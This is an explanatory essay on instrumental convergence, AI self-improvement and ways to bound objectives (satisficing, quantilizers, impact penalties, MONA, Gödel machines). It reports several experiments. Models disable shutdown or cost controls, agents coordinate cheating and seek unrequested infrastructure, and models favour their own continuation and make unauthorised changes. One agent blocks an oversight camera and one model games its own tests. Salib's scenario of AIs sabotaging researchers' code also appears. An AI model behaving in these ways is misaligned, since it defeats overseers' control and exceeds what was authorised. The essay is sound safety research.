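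Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, supported Omohundro's argument with a mathematical model. They divided an imaginary universe into regions where an agent can use and gain resources. They argued that the agent will generally take resources even from regions it doesn't care about, if it gains at least as much as it uses up and its goals give it no specific reason to hold back. But they assumed that the agent always takes the best possible strategy, which critics doubt trained systems do. The agent's score also depends only on how the universe ends up, so a delay doesn't in itself lower the score, whereas a robot with a month to chop wood would chop less if it were delayed.

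The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis conflates what is useful to have with what is rational to pursue. Gallow grants that many things on the list would be useful, but pursuing them may not be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach many goals, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if a superintelligent agent only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to enhance its mind first, because that would delay the milk, as when H is below the threshold for the chopping robot.

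Gallow then uses decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. Such an agent is somewhat biased towards three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its desires, and those that give it more choices later. The last bias appears in a small game where, each day, the agent can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next one. With five prizes and random preferences among them, there is only a one-in-five chance that the agent likes the first prize best, so it will usually wait.

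Gallow finds no such bias towards cognitive enhancement, and if anything a slight bias against it, because an agent that doesn't know how it will choose after an upgrade is leaving more to chance. This counts against the idea that nearly every intelligent agent will try to improve itself. But it tells us less about the chopping robot, because a designer who trains a robot to chop wood isn't picking its desires at random. Gallow mentions that training for a task may make a desire to do that task more likely, but sets the point aside. If the robot does end up trying to produce as many logs as possible, we can calculate whether an upgrade would help it do so, and over a long enough job it would.

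*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related reply to Gallow about a different incentive that an agent may have, the incentive to avoid human override. It derives this incentive without assuming any particular distribution of goals, but concedes that it is an open question how strong the incentive is.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, separates the two claims in much the same way and adds a stronger one. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Showing that AI threatens humanity requires showing that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering people, not just that they would pursue some power.

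Thorstad also criticizes attempts to prove that agents will seek power, in particular a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. To see the basic idea, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between two other states. If we shuffle three different rewards among these three outcomes, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a third of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues prove much more generally that keeping options open is better for most shuffles of the rewards.

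Thorstad replies that the count depends on how we divide up the options. If we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there and stay. The deeper objection is that training doesn't assign rewards at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing a hundred other ways to harm her doesn't make Thorstad more likely to harm her.

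Neither philosopher denies that better abilities are useful for many goals. Thorstad mainly argues against claims of catastrophe, while the chopping robot's designer worries only that the robot might install a single upgrade nobody asked for. That would only require the robot to care slightly too little about the designer's wishes. Thorstad is right that a language model can usually understand that an instruction doesn't justify every means of carrying it out. But models sometimes cheat knowingly, so understanding may not be enough to prevent this.

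### Why a robot might fear its successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib accepts much of the standard argument about AI risk and uses it to argue that a capable AI would not want to keep improving itself. He reasons that if a more capable AI with different goals would be dangerous to people, it would also be dangerous to the AI that created it. The standard view, that a capable machine would keep improving itself, goes back at least to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Joshua Gans had already challenged that view with economic models, but Salib's argument does not rely on two of Gans's debatable assumptions, one of which is that an AI could never work out how to give its successor the right goals.

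Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips. Its objective rewards paper clips, but because it earned its rewards by bending metal, it may have come to value bending for its own sake. If it trains a more capable successor on the same objective, the successor may discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. The successor would be an improvement by the original objective, but a failure from the first AI's point of view, because it would use up metal on the wrong activity. The first AI can copy its objective exactly but can't copy what it has come to value, because those values are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

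Suppose there is a 10% chance that the upgraded robot turns to some other activity and splits no logs. Its expected output is then 0.9 × 480, or 432 logs a day. That is an 8% gain instead of 20%, and the upgrade breaks even only after 135 days. If the chance is one in six, expected output is 400 logs a day, the same as without the upgrade, so the upgrade never breaks even.

According to Salib, whether an AI will improve itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognize the risk, improve itself, and ensure that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib expects these abilities to arrive in that order because each is harder than the one before. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, far fewer can build one, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee its goals. So an AI with roughly human abilities would probably recognize the danger and put off improving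 itself until it knew how to pass on its goals.

This argument works best against upgrades that involve retraining. A faster processor is less likely to change the robot's values, though Salib thinks even that could produce new goals. A sharper axe won't change its values at all. People might also keep improving AI themselves. Salib suggests that AIs could work together to prevent this too, for example by putting bugs in researchers' code, but a robot that sabotages its designer's upgrades is not keeping to its task. Designers could instead leave all improvement to people and to separate services limited to their own tasks, as the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed.

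Salib also assumes that an AI would care about keeping its present goals. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes supports this, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, the robot has less reason to avoid creating a successor with different goals, and Omohundro's claim that systems will protect their goals is weaker.

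### What models do in tests

Researchers have begun to test whether current models behave as these arguments predict, though they have mostly tested for self-preservation and resource-seeking, not self-improvement. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, an agent has to save a training run before a cost-control system ends it. The official procedure is to store its progress and request more time, and the shortcut is to disable the cost control. In another, the shortcut is to tamper with the controls that are about to shut down the machine the agent is working on.

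The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version of the jobs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. So the models seem to have taken the shortcuts mainly because they needed them to finish the job, not because of a general tendency to seek resources or survival.

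A case at OpenAI fits Omohundro's argument better. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research described how more than 1,200 agents set up a message board to coordinate cheating on security tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible to solve honestly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that it was a generally useful capability. No task called for this, and it is much closer to self-improvement than anything in the *Instrumental Choices* tests, although it didn't involve changing the model itself.

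Instrumental reasoning became less common over the course of reward training in one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, although such training might be expected to strengthen these tendencies because it makes a model better at reaching an objective. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested saved versions of the model on the same 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown and copying itself. A second model judged whether the answers showed instrumental reasoning. The share that did was 25.0% after fine-tuning on example answers and 38.2% after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers. In the last stage, reward training, the share reached 46.1% early on but fell to 11.8% in the finished model.

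This is evidence against a simple rule that more reward training makes a model more power-seeking. But the test covered only the model's written answers, not its actions, and the result may not hold for other models. The peak is also uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers from that version.

Other tests of self-preservation give mixed results. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models choosing between themselves and a replacement tended to favour themselves when the replacement was only slightly better, and less so as its advantage grew. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for energy in 83.3% of trials when energy was running out, but in only 16.7% when the researchers called the situation a game. The four other models in that comparison never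 attacked. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and finds only weak evidence of self-preservation. In one study's scenarios, the model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully, so it may have just been solving the problem it was given.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on self-improvement. It reports 54 experiments in which six models could change themselves under different instructions, including one to improve and one to pursue happiness. The main influence on when a model settled, or stopped changing itself, was which model it was. Claude told to improve behaved more like Claude told to be happy than like GPT-4o told to improve. Gemini and Grok did not settle in any of their three improvement runs. The models settled most often when they were left free to choose.

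A system that maximizes its goal should change itself more when the goal rewards improvement, so these results look more like the habits that Omohundro's critics describe. However, each combination of model and instruction had few runs. The experiment also invited the models to modify themselves, so it can't show whether they would have done so uninvited.

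## Can an objective be written that stops at the task?

If an objective gives full credit for 4,000 logs and nothing for extra logs or speed, a robot that can meet its deadline gains nothing by upgrading itself. This is a *bounded objective*, one that gives no credit, or a penalty, for effort or effects beyond the task. Researchers have proposed several ways to write one, but most have a gap.

### A goal with an end

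The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the first very capable machines should have goals that stop at the task. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, defines such a goal as one that a system can achieve as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of the world, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Split 400 logs from this pile today" seems to meet this definition. "Make as many paper clips as possible" doesn't, because more effort always produces more paper clips.

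Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts a task-directed AI, which would carry out a series of orders from people, with a "Sovereign", which would pursue long-term goals on its own. The task-directed AI can ask its user questions as it works, and it needs no more ability than the job requires. Its designers have to describe a safe way of doing one job, which should be easier than describing everything people value. Even so, the article suggests that this only reduces the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

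A commenter below the article objects that such a machine needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. That would be a serious problem for a system that runs a company, but it hardly matters for a wood-chopping robot whose designer gives it one order a day.

People already give general-purpose models limited orders, but a limited order is not a bounded objective, because whatever a model has learned to pursue may extend beyond the order. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office jobs and listed the changes that each request authorized. One request was to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and some models also commented on a linked internal ticket. The paper counted every unauthorized change, harmful or not, as the chopping robot's designer would. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in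 11.0% of runs on jobs that tempted them to do something extra. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

### Stopping at 400 logs

The obvious way to bound an objective is to set a target. Suppose the robot gets 1 point if it has split at least 400 logs and 0 otherwise, so splitting a 401st adds nothing to its score.

The robot can't be certain how many logs it has split. Suppose that one in every 100 logs it counts as split is only cracked (an invented figure). When its counter reaches 400, the chance that it has split 400 logs is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. If it chops for 12 more minutes and the counter reaches 410, the chance rises to 99.7%. After another 12 minutes, at 420, the chance that it is still short is less than one in 100 million. Because that chance is never zero, each extra log still raises its expected score very slightly. Its score doesn't drop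 for using wood or time, so it keeps chopping until it runs out of logs.

Arbital makes the same argument about the sorcerer's apprentice. Suppose the broom gets full marks once the cauldron is 90% full. It can't be sure the cauldron has reached that level, because its eyes might be faulty, so another bucket always makes success a little more likely. A limit on quantity therefore doesn't stop a machine that maximizes its expected score, though it would stop a simpler one.

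One repair is to apply the threshold to the plan instead of the result. The robot accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing 400 split logs. A plan to stop when the counter reaches 410 meets that threshold, and a longer plan doesn't count as better. This is a form of *satisficing*, or settling for an option that is good enough. Arbital tentatively accepts that such a goal comes to an end, but adds that designers would have to check every part of the system for any smaller process that still tries to maximize something.

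The threshold rules out bad plans but not extreme ones. Splitting 4,000 logs also passes, as does taking the neighbour's hydraulic splitter without asking. All these plans are equally acceptable under the objective, so the robot's choice depends on how it searches. If it starts from yesterday's swing, it will probably chop as it did yesterday. If it starts from whatever a general-purpose model suggests, the designer can't predict what it will do.

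A satisficer can meet its target by putting a maximizer in charge. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong points out that a maximizer generally serves a goal at least as well as a satisficer does. So a satisficer that can reach its target can usually also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer, and that may be the simplest plan when the job is complicated and rewriting itself is easy. A commenter adds that forbidding the system to change its own code wouldn't help, because it could build a maximizer instead. Even if the chopping robot stopped at 410 logs, a helper it had built to split as many as possible would keep going.

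Another commenter describes a case in which a satisficer *has* to change. Sally is on a game show and will accept any strategy with an expected prize of at least nine paper clips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected prize is (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would wait for the ten, so its expected prize is 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

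Others reply that a satisficer already on course for its target gains nothing by changing. Sally could also plan in advance to refuse the nine, without rewriting herself. These are good objections to the word "want" in Armstrong's title, but a robot that is indifferent between chopping wood and building a maximizer might still build one. The danger depends on what the robot can build, and is greater for a general-purpose model with access to a computer than for the tuner, which can't write a program.

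Satisficing does remove one reason to look for a better method. As long as the usual swing passes the 95% test, the robot gains nothing from a faster one. But if the logs freeze in January and the usual swing no longer produces 400, the robot has a reason to search again, and the threshold doesn't limit which methods it may find.

### Choosing among ordinary methods

A satisficer treats all plans above the threshold alike, however strange they are. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system that favours ordinary plans. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a *quantilizer* starts with a probability for each action, such as how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction, q.

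Suppose the designer records 1,000 equally common ways woodcutters work and ranks them by speed. With q = 0.1, the robot picks at random from the fastest 100 and never uses the other 900. Each of the fastest 100 had a 1 in 1,000 chance in the original record and now has a 1 in 100 chance, which is ten times as high.

The same holds for any q. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of method a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows, no method becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

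Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that method a does, which is never below zero. If we multiply both sides by h(a) and add up all the methods, we get a limit on expected harm:

sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the ordinary harm on average. This bound holds even if the quantilizer has no information about which methods are harmful.

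Suppose one of the 1,000 methods throws splinters into the road and does 5,000 worth of damage a day, while the rest are harmless. Choosing from the whole record would cost 5 a day on average. The worst case for the designer is that the dangerous method is also the fastest:

| q | Methods the robot picks from | Chance of the dangerous method | Average damage a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
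| 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 50 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 500 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 5,000 |

In the top row, the robot imitates woodcutters and is no better than they are on average. In the bottom row, it always uses the fastest method in the record, which is the dangerous one. If the dangerous method had been slow, a small q would have excluded it, but the designer can't count on that.

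A quantilizer can also exclude harmless methods, which a target of 400 logs can't do. If no woodcutter in the record uses a hydraulic splitter, D(a) for the splitter is zero and the robot will never choose it. If 20 of the 1,000 do, and they are the fastest, the robot will choose a splitter on one day in five with q = 0.1 and every day with q = 0.02. The designer can prevent this by leaving those 20 out. Similarly, a quantilizer won't hand its work to a maximizer if nobody in the record would do so. But this also rules out better swings that aren't in the record, and if the record contains only one swing, the robot can only use that one.

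The limit applies to a single choice. If the robot makes a separate choice for each of three swings, with q = 0.1 each time, a dangerous sequence of three can become 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The designer could have the robot choose one plan for the whole day, but would then need a record of whole days. The ordinary level of harm also has to be low when the robot does the work. A swing that is safe when made by a person who looks up as a child approaches may not be safe when made by a machine that doesn't look up.

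Carey found that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. It holds when the score leaves out costs, as a count of logs leaves out splinters in the road. If the score mostly leaves out benefits, either imitation or plain maximizing has a better guarantee. The guarantee doesn't carry over to the more common technique of adding a reward for the score to a reward for resembling the demonstrations. That technique can lead to arbitrarily bad results if the score is wrong.

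Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned points for leaning forward, so a learner that maximized its points fell over. In another, a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than maximizers at what the designer wanted on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee held only for pinball, so it did not cover the hopping task, where quantilizers did best against imitation.

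These were small simulations from 2019, and how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter. A rough substitute for training is to let a general-purpose model propose ten plans and carry out the best. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so its chance of being chosen is at most ten times its chance of being proposed in a single try, the same limit as for q = 0.1. The model's ordinary proposals may well include a hydraulic splitter, however. The substitute is easy to use, but it shows how modest quantilizing is, since it amounts to asking ten woodcutters and copying the best one.

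### Charging for side effects

A quantilizer needs a record of ordinary behaviour, whereas an *impact penalty* needs only a way to measure how much an action changes the world, so that the robot can be penalised for the change. The hard part is deciding which changes count, because splitting a log also changes the world.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure how much an action changes what the robot *could* do. They give it a set of side goals, which can be completely random. For each goal i, the robot learns Qᵢ(s, a), the score it could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), the score it could expect if it first did nothing for a moment. The penalty adds up the differences, whether they are gains or losses:

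penalty = sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

score = reward − λ × penalty / sum over all i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. To the extent that the method works, it does so because different goals often depend on the same things. A robot that smashes a machine can no longer do any of the jobs that need it, so measuring the robot's ability to achieve even random goals tends to reveal the damage.

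Suppose the chopping robot has three side goals and could score 10 on each after doing nothing, or 30 in total. (These figures are invented too.) Splitting one log with the axe earns 1 point and changes the three scores by 0.3 in total. In the same time, the robot could knock down the fence and reach some drier logs, which would earn 1.2 points but change the scores by 9:

| λ | Splitting a log normally | Knocking down the fence |
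|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 150 | −0.5 | −43.8 |

When λ is 0 or 0.5, the robot takes down the fence. When λ is 1, it leaves the fence up. When λ is 150, the penalty for splitting a log exceeds the reward, so the robot stands still.

The hydraulic splitter works three times as fast as the axe, so it would earn 3 points in the same time. If fetching it changes the side scores by 3 and λ is 1, the robot would get 3 − 3/30, or 2.9, compared with 0.99 with the axe. So a penalty that protects the fence doesn't keep the robot from using a new tool that is useful and fairly harmless.

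Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that same step, because two other baselines can make the robot behave badly. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the robot is penalized for changes it didn't cause, and may interfere to prevent them. For example, it might stop the designer from carrying off the split logs. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt would save it, collect the reward, and put it back on the belt to break.

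They tested these choices in five small grid worlds, each designed around one mistake. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a vase back in danger after rescuing it, or stop a pallet on its way to somebody. An ordinary reward learner failed the first three tests, and the full method passed all five. A version that penalized only the loss of abilities disabled the off-switch, because staying on didn't reduce the agent's abilities. But the successful agent was a planner with a perfect model of its world. The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test, because it compared single steps and so underestimated the delayed effect of staying on.

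Grid worlds with a few dozen states are a long way from a yard. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned points for adding or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed unrelated green ones. They used a single side goal, which the system generated for itself from random exploration. The results compare with a learner that had no penalty:

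| Job | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, easy version | Higher | 28% as many |
| Adding cells, with more green cells in the way | Lower | 63% as many |
| Adding cells, while others appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |
| Removing cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

This is a good result for a method that had no instruction to protect green cells, and on three of the four jobs the agent lost little or no reward by being cautious. But between a quarter and three-quarters of the side effects remained, and when the researchers made the penalty too large, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also affects only the behavior the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training, and those would do more harm with a real axe than in a game.

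Even a good penalty for side effects can have odd results if the system maximizes its score too hard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a machine that paints one car pink, as asked, and then goes to strange lengths to reduce its effect on everything else. The article argues for combining the penalty with a small goal, in a machine that does not try to perfect either.

Few researchers have trained current language models with such penalties. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that work on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly measured them afterwards. Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a similar idea in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, but they used scores from weaker models in place of side goals, and used them to filter a model's proposed actions rather than to train it. In a text adventure game, this cut ethical violations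 from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

### Shortening the horizon

An objective can also have a time limit. Under the upgrade formula, a five-minute software update that raises the rate of output by 20% increases total output only if the job lasts more than 30 minutes. If the robot's objective covers only the log on the block, which takes 72 seconds, such an update is never worthwhile. An objective that covers an eight-hour day rules out the ten-day upgrade but not the five-minute one.

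Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a theoretical design called BoMAI, which combines a short horizon with a sealed room. The agent works in the room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It maximizes only the rewards in the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door to leave. The agent can't affect the outside world before then, and afterwards it has no rewards left to gain. So it has no incentive to take over anything outside, even if it has learned how.

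The hard part is ensuring that the agent learns this. From its experience, it might infer that its rewards depend on events outside the room, and try to influence them. Cohen and colleagues therefore make it favour explanations that need little memory, and assume that an explanation involving the outside world needs more memory than one that doesn't. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that the agent is unambitious after enough experience. The proof doesn't cover everything it might do before then, and nobody could run the algorithm on a real computer.

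Under these rules, a chopping robot shut in a shed would have no incentive to do anything about the fence outside. But the proof does not show that the robot would use the axe rather than a splitter that happened to be in the shed.

A short horizon also rules out sensible preparation. A robot that cares only about the current log will never sharpen its axe. *MONA* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, tries to fix this by separating two kinds of foresight. An ordinary reward learner gives an action credit for the rewards that actually follow it. With MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

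ordinary credit = immediate reward + later rewards

MONA credit = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for the time it spends sharpening the axe but gains 6 later, and loses 1 point for covering the yard camera but later avoids 5 in penalties for unsplit logs. An ordinary learner gives sharpening a credit of 5 and covering the camera a credit of 4, so it learns to do both. A MONA overseer might give sharpening an approval of 3 and covering the camera an approval of −3. These approvals replace the later points, so the credits become 2 and −4, and the robot learns only to sharpen the axe. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the whole scheme, only to see no use in putting a tarpaulin over the camera.

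One of the DeepMind experiments resembles the problem of stopping at a target. An agent in a grid world earned points for pushing boxes into a hole. Its designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera was there to stop the agent after the first. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more. With MONA, it pushed in only one. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed this incentive, because approval for the tests didn't depend on whether the model later passed them.

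MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step. If one blow cracks a knotty log enough that the camera stops registering it as whole, and the robot is rewarded at once, it will learn that blow. The researchers describe MONA as trading multi-step gaming for a single-step kind that is easier to deal with. The overseer also limits what the robot can achieve, because a long plan earns no credit if the overseer sees no point in it, however well it would work. AlphaGo's 37th move might have fared badly under such a rule, since professional commentators at first suspected a mistake.

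### Harmful overreach and harmless improvement

The designer is worried about two different things: that the robot will do damage, and that it will find a better method even if the method is harmless. The proposals do better on the first:

| Proposal | Does it prevent harmful overreach? | Does it prevent harmless better methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing at 400 logs | It removes the reward for extra logs, but allows extreme methods | No, though the robot has no reason to look for one while the old method passes |
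| Quantilizer | It limits expected harm to 1/q times the ordinary level for each choice | Yes, if the method isn't in the record |
| Impact penalty | Partly, in simulations, if λ and the baseline are right | Only if they change a lot else |
| Boxed agent | Outside the box, in theory and in the limit | No |
| MONA | It removes the incentive for multi-step schemes that the overseer doesn't approve | Only multi-step ones that the overseer doesn't approve |

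The columns differ because most of these proposals rely on detecting some sign of trouble, such as a large side effect or an influence outside the room, and a slightly better swing has no such sign. Excluding it requires telling the system which methods are acceptable, through either a record of what people do or an overseer who withholds approval. That is possible, but it brings back some of the work of prescribing the method, and the more strictly the designer prescribes it, the less the robot can learn.

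A designer who would accept a better swing has more options. The objective could have the robot choose at random among ordinary plans that will probably produce 400 logs, penalize it for large side effects, and give it no credit for anything that happens after today. Each part would address some of the problems the others miss. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a working robot, and it assumes that a robot trained on such an objective will pursue it.

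## Can self-improvement be kept within bounds?

A bounded objective helps only if the robot keeps learning by the procedure its designer wrote. A robot that can rewrite its own program could delete the penalty for knocking down the fence. Most learning changes far less than that, so the designer needs to know where ordinary learning ends and self-modification begins.

### Is there a line between learning and self-modification?

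The line between ordinary learning and self-improvement seems clear in the tuner's case. The tuner changes its force setting after every blow, which is ordinary learning. If it changed its learning rate, γ, it would be changing how it learns.

But suppose the designer adds a rule that halves γ whenever an error is larger than the one before. The tuner starts with γg at 2.2, misses by 8 cm and then by 9.6 cm, and the rule cuts γg to 1.1. The next error is under 1 cm. The robot has repaired its own learning, but the designer wrote the repair, so we could equally say the robot has a slightly bigger learning procedure that never changes. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) takes this view of learners that switch between update rules. Samuel's checkers program similarly replaced terms in its own formula by a fixed rule.

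A more useful question is which parts of a system its own activity can change. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list five: parameters, training data, objective, architecture and code. Ordinary training changes only the parameters. A model that grades its own answers and learns from the grades also changes its training data and its objective. According to the paper, a system that redesigns all five was still theoretical.

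### The robot that builds a calculator

One way to avoid the problem is to build a powerful AI that doesn't rewrite itself. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a system made of algorithms that people understand. It might get its power from a very large cluster of computers while its builders monitor what it is working on. Many safety problems would then be much simpler. The builders would give up whatever the system could gain by improving itself, and nobody knows how much that is. The loss could be a serious handicap in a race between AI companies, but it hardly matters for a simple task such as chopping wood.

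The article warns that builders can't get such a system just by intending to. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they didn't like how they did arithmetic, so they made calculators from materials around them. A chopping robot with locked software could do something similar. If its planner is slow at choosing the next log, it might lay the logs out in order of thickness, so that the right one is always the nearest. Its program would be the same, but it would choose logs differently. The article expects that a system that thinks very differently from how it would prefer to think would need constant supervision, and that some workarounds might still get through.

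A commenter below the article rejects the distinction, arguing that self-modification is just AI systems doing AI design. People already use powerful software to develop AI, the software will keep getting better, and eventually people will have nothing left to add. If this year's systems are under control, letting them help design next year's shouldn't make control much harder. If a system designs a successor against its owners' wishes, they had already lost control of it.

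The reply is that skill at designing AI and skill at controlling it may not advance together. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, managed some self-improvement, but Lenat had to handle all the problems of control himself. Future systems might likewise be very good at building better AI but no help in controlling it. According to the reply, a neural network in training does "improve itself" in a sense, but not the sense that matters, because people still understand the algorithm afterwards. The commenter thinks AI would probably be of some help with control, but grants that progress in AI is easier to test than progress in control, which may need a human judge.

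The critic seems right that a program editing its own files is no different from one editing another program's. The coding agents that Xiao and colleagues studied rewrote a robot's training code, and the robot's owner would hardly care that the agents and the robot were separate. But as the reply points out, the designer could lose the benefit of earlier testing. A designer who has tested a learner that adjusts three numbers knows roughly what it can do. If the robot replaces that learner with one of its own design, those tests are no longer much of a guide to what the new learner can do.

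### A proof before every change

The strictest safeguard is to allow a change only after proving that it is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical program that works this way, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of the program acts in the world, and another searches for proofs. Its axioms, or starting assumptions, describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the score it should maximize.

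The searching part looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now leads to a higher expected score than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, it makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the searching part itself. Leaving the program alone would let it keep searching, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile.

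Before installing the ten-day upgrade, for example, the machine would have to prove that the job is likely to last more than 60 days, that the new software raises output, and that it can't expect to do better by waiting. The arithmetic is easy, but the rest of the proof depends on axioms about wood, axes and weather. If one of those axioms is wrong, the machine can make a bad change even though its proof is valid.

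A Gödel machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove will raise its score. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but the machine would probably run out of time and memory before that limit mattered. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Even if somebody did, the proof requirement wouldn't confine it to the task its designer intended, because it allows any change that provably raises the score, however drastic.

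*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a system that works without proofs. It starts from a small "seed" of code and builds models of its surroundings and of itself while it runs. It keeps adding components and gives less weight to those that perform badly. A prototype learned to take part in real-time dialogue with people by observing such dialogue. AERA can rewrite much of itself, but not the part that manages its motivations, because changing that part might let it escape its designers' constraints.

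AERA therefore protects the goal but leaves the methods open. Its makers wanted it to handle tasks and places nobody had described in advance. They say an operator can't control it directly and can only give it instructions, which it evaluates against what it knows. That may suit a machine that has to work alone for years, but the chopping robot's designer would find it hard to accept.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

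Since 2025 several teams have replaced the proof with a test. Their systems are coding agents that rewrite their own *scaffold*, the code around a language model that determines which tools it can use, what it remembers and how it checks its work. The model itself does not change.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with one agent that had a command line and a crude file editor. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent read its own test records, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version then took a programming test and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

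After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, up from 20.0%. The improvements were sensible and rather ordinary. For example, the agent gave itself an editor that could replace a few words instead of a whole file, and it began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the rewriting, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress tapered off quickly, so the later agents seem to have been better than the original at improving agents.

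Two of the versions leading to the best agent scored lower than their parents. This does little harm on a computer, but a robot that tested new versions of itself on the job would have to chop with the bad ones too.

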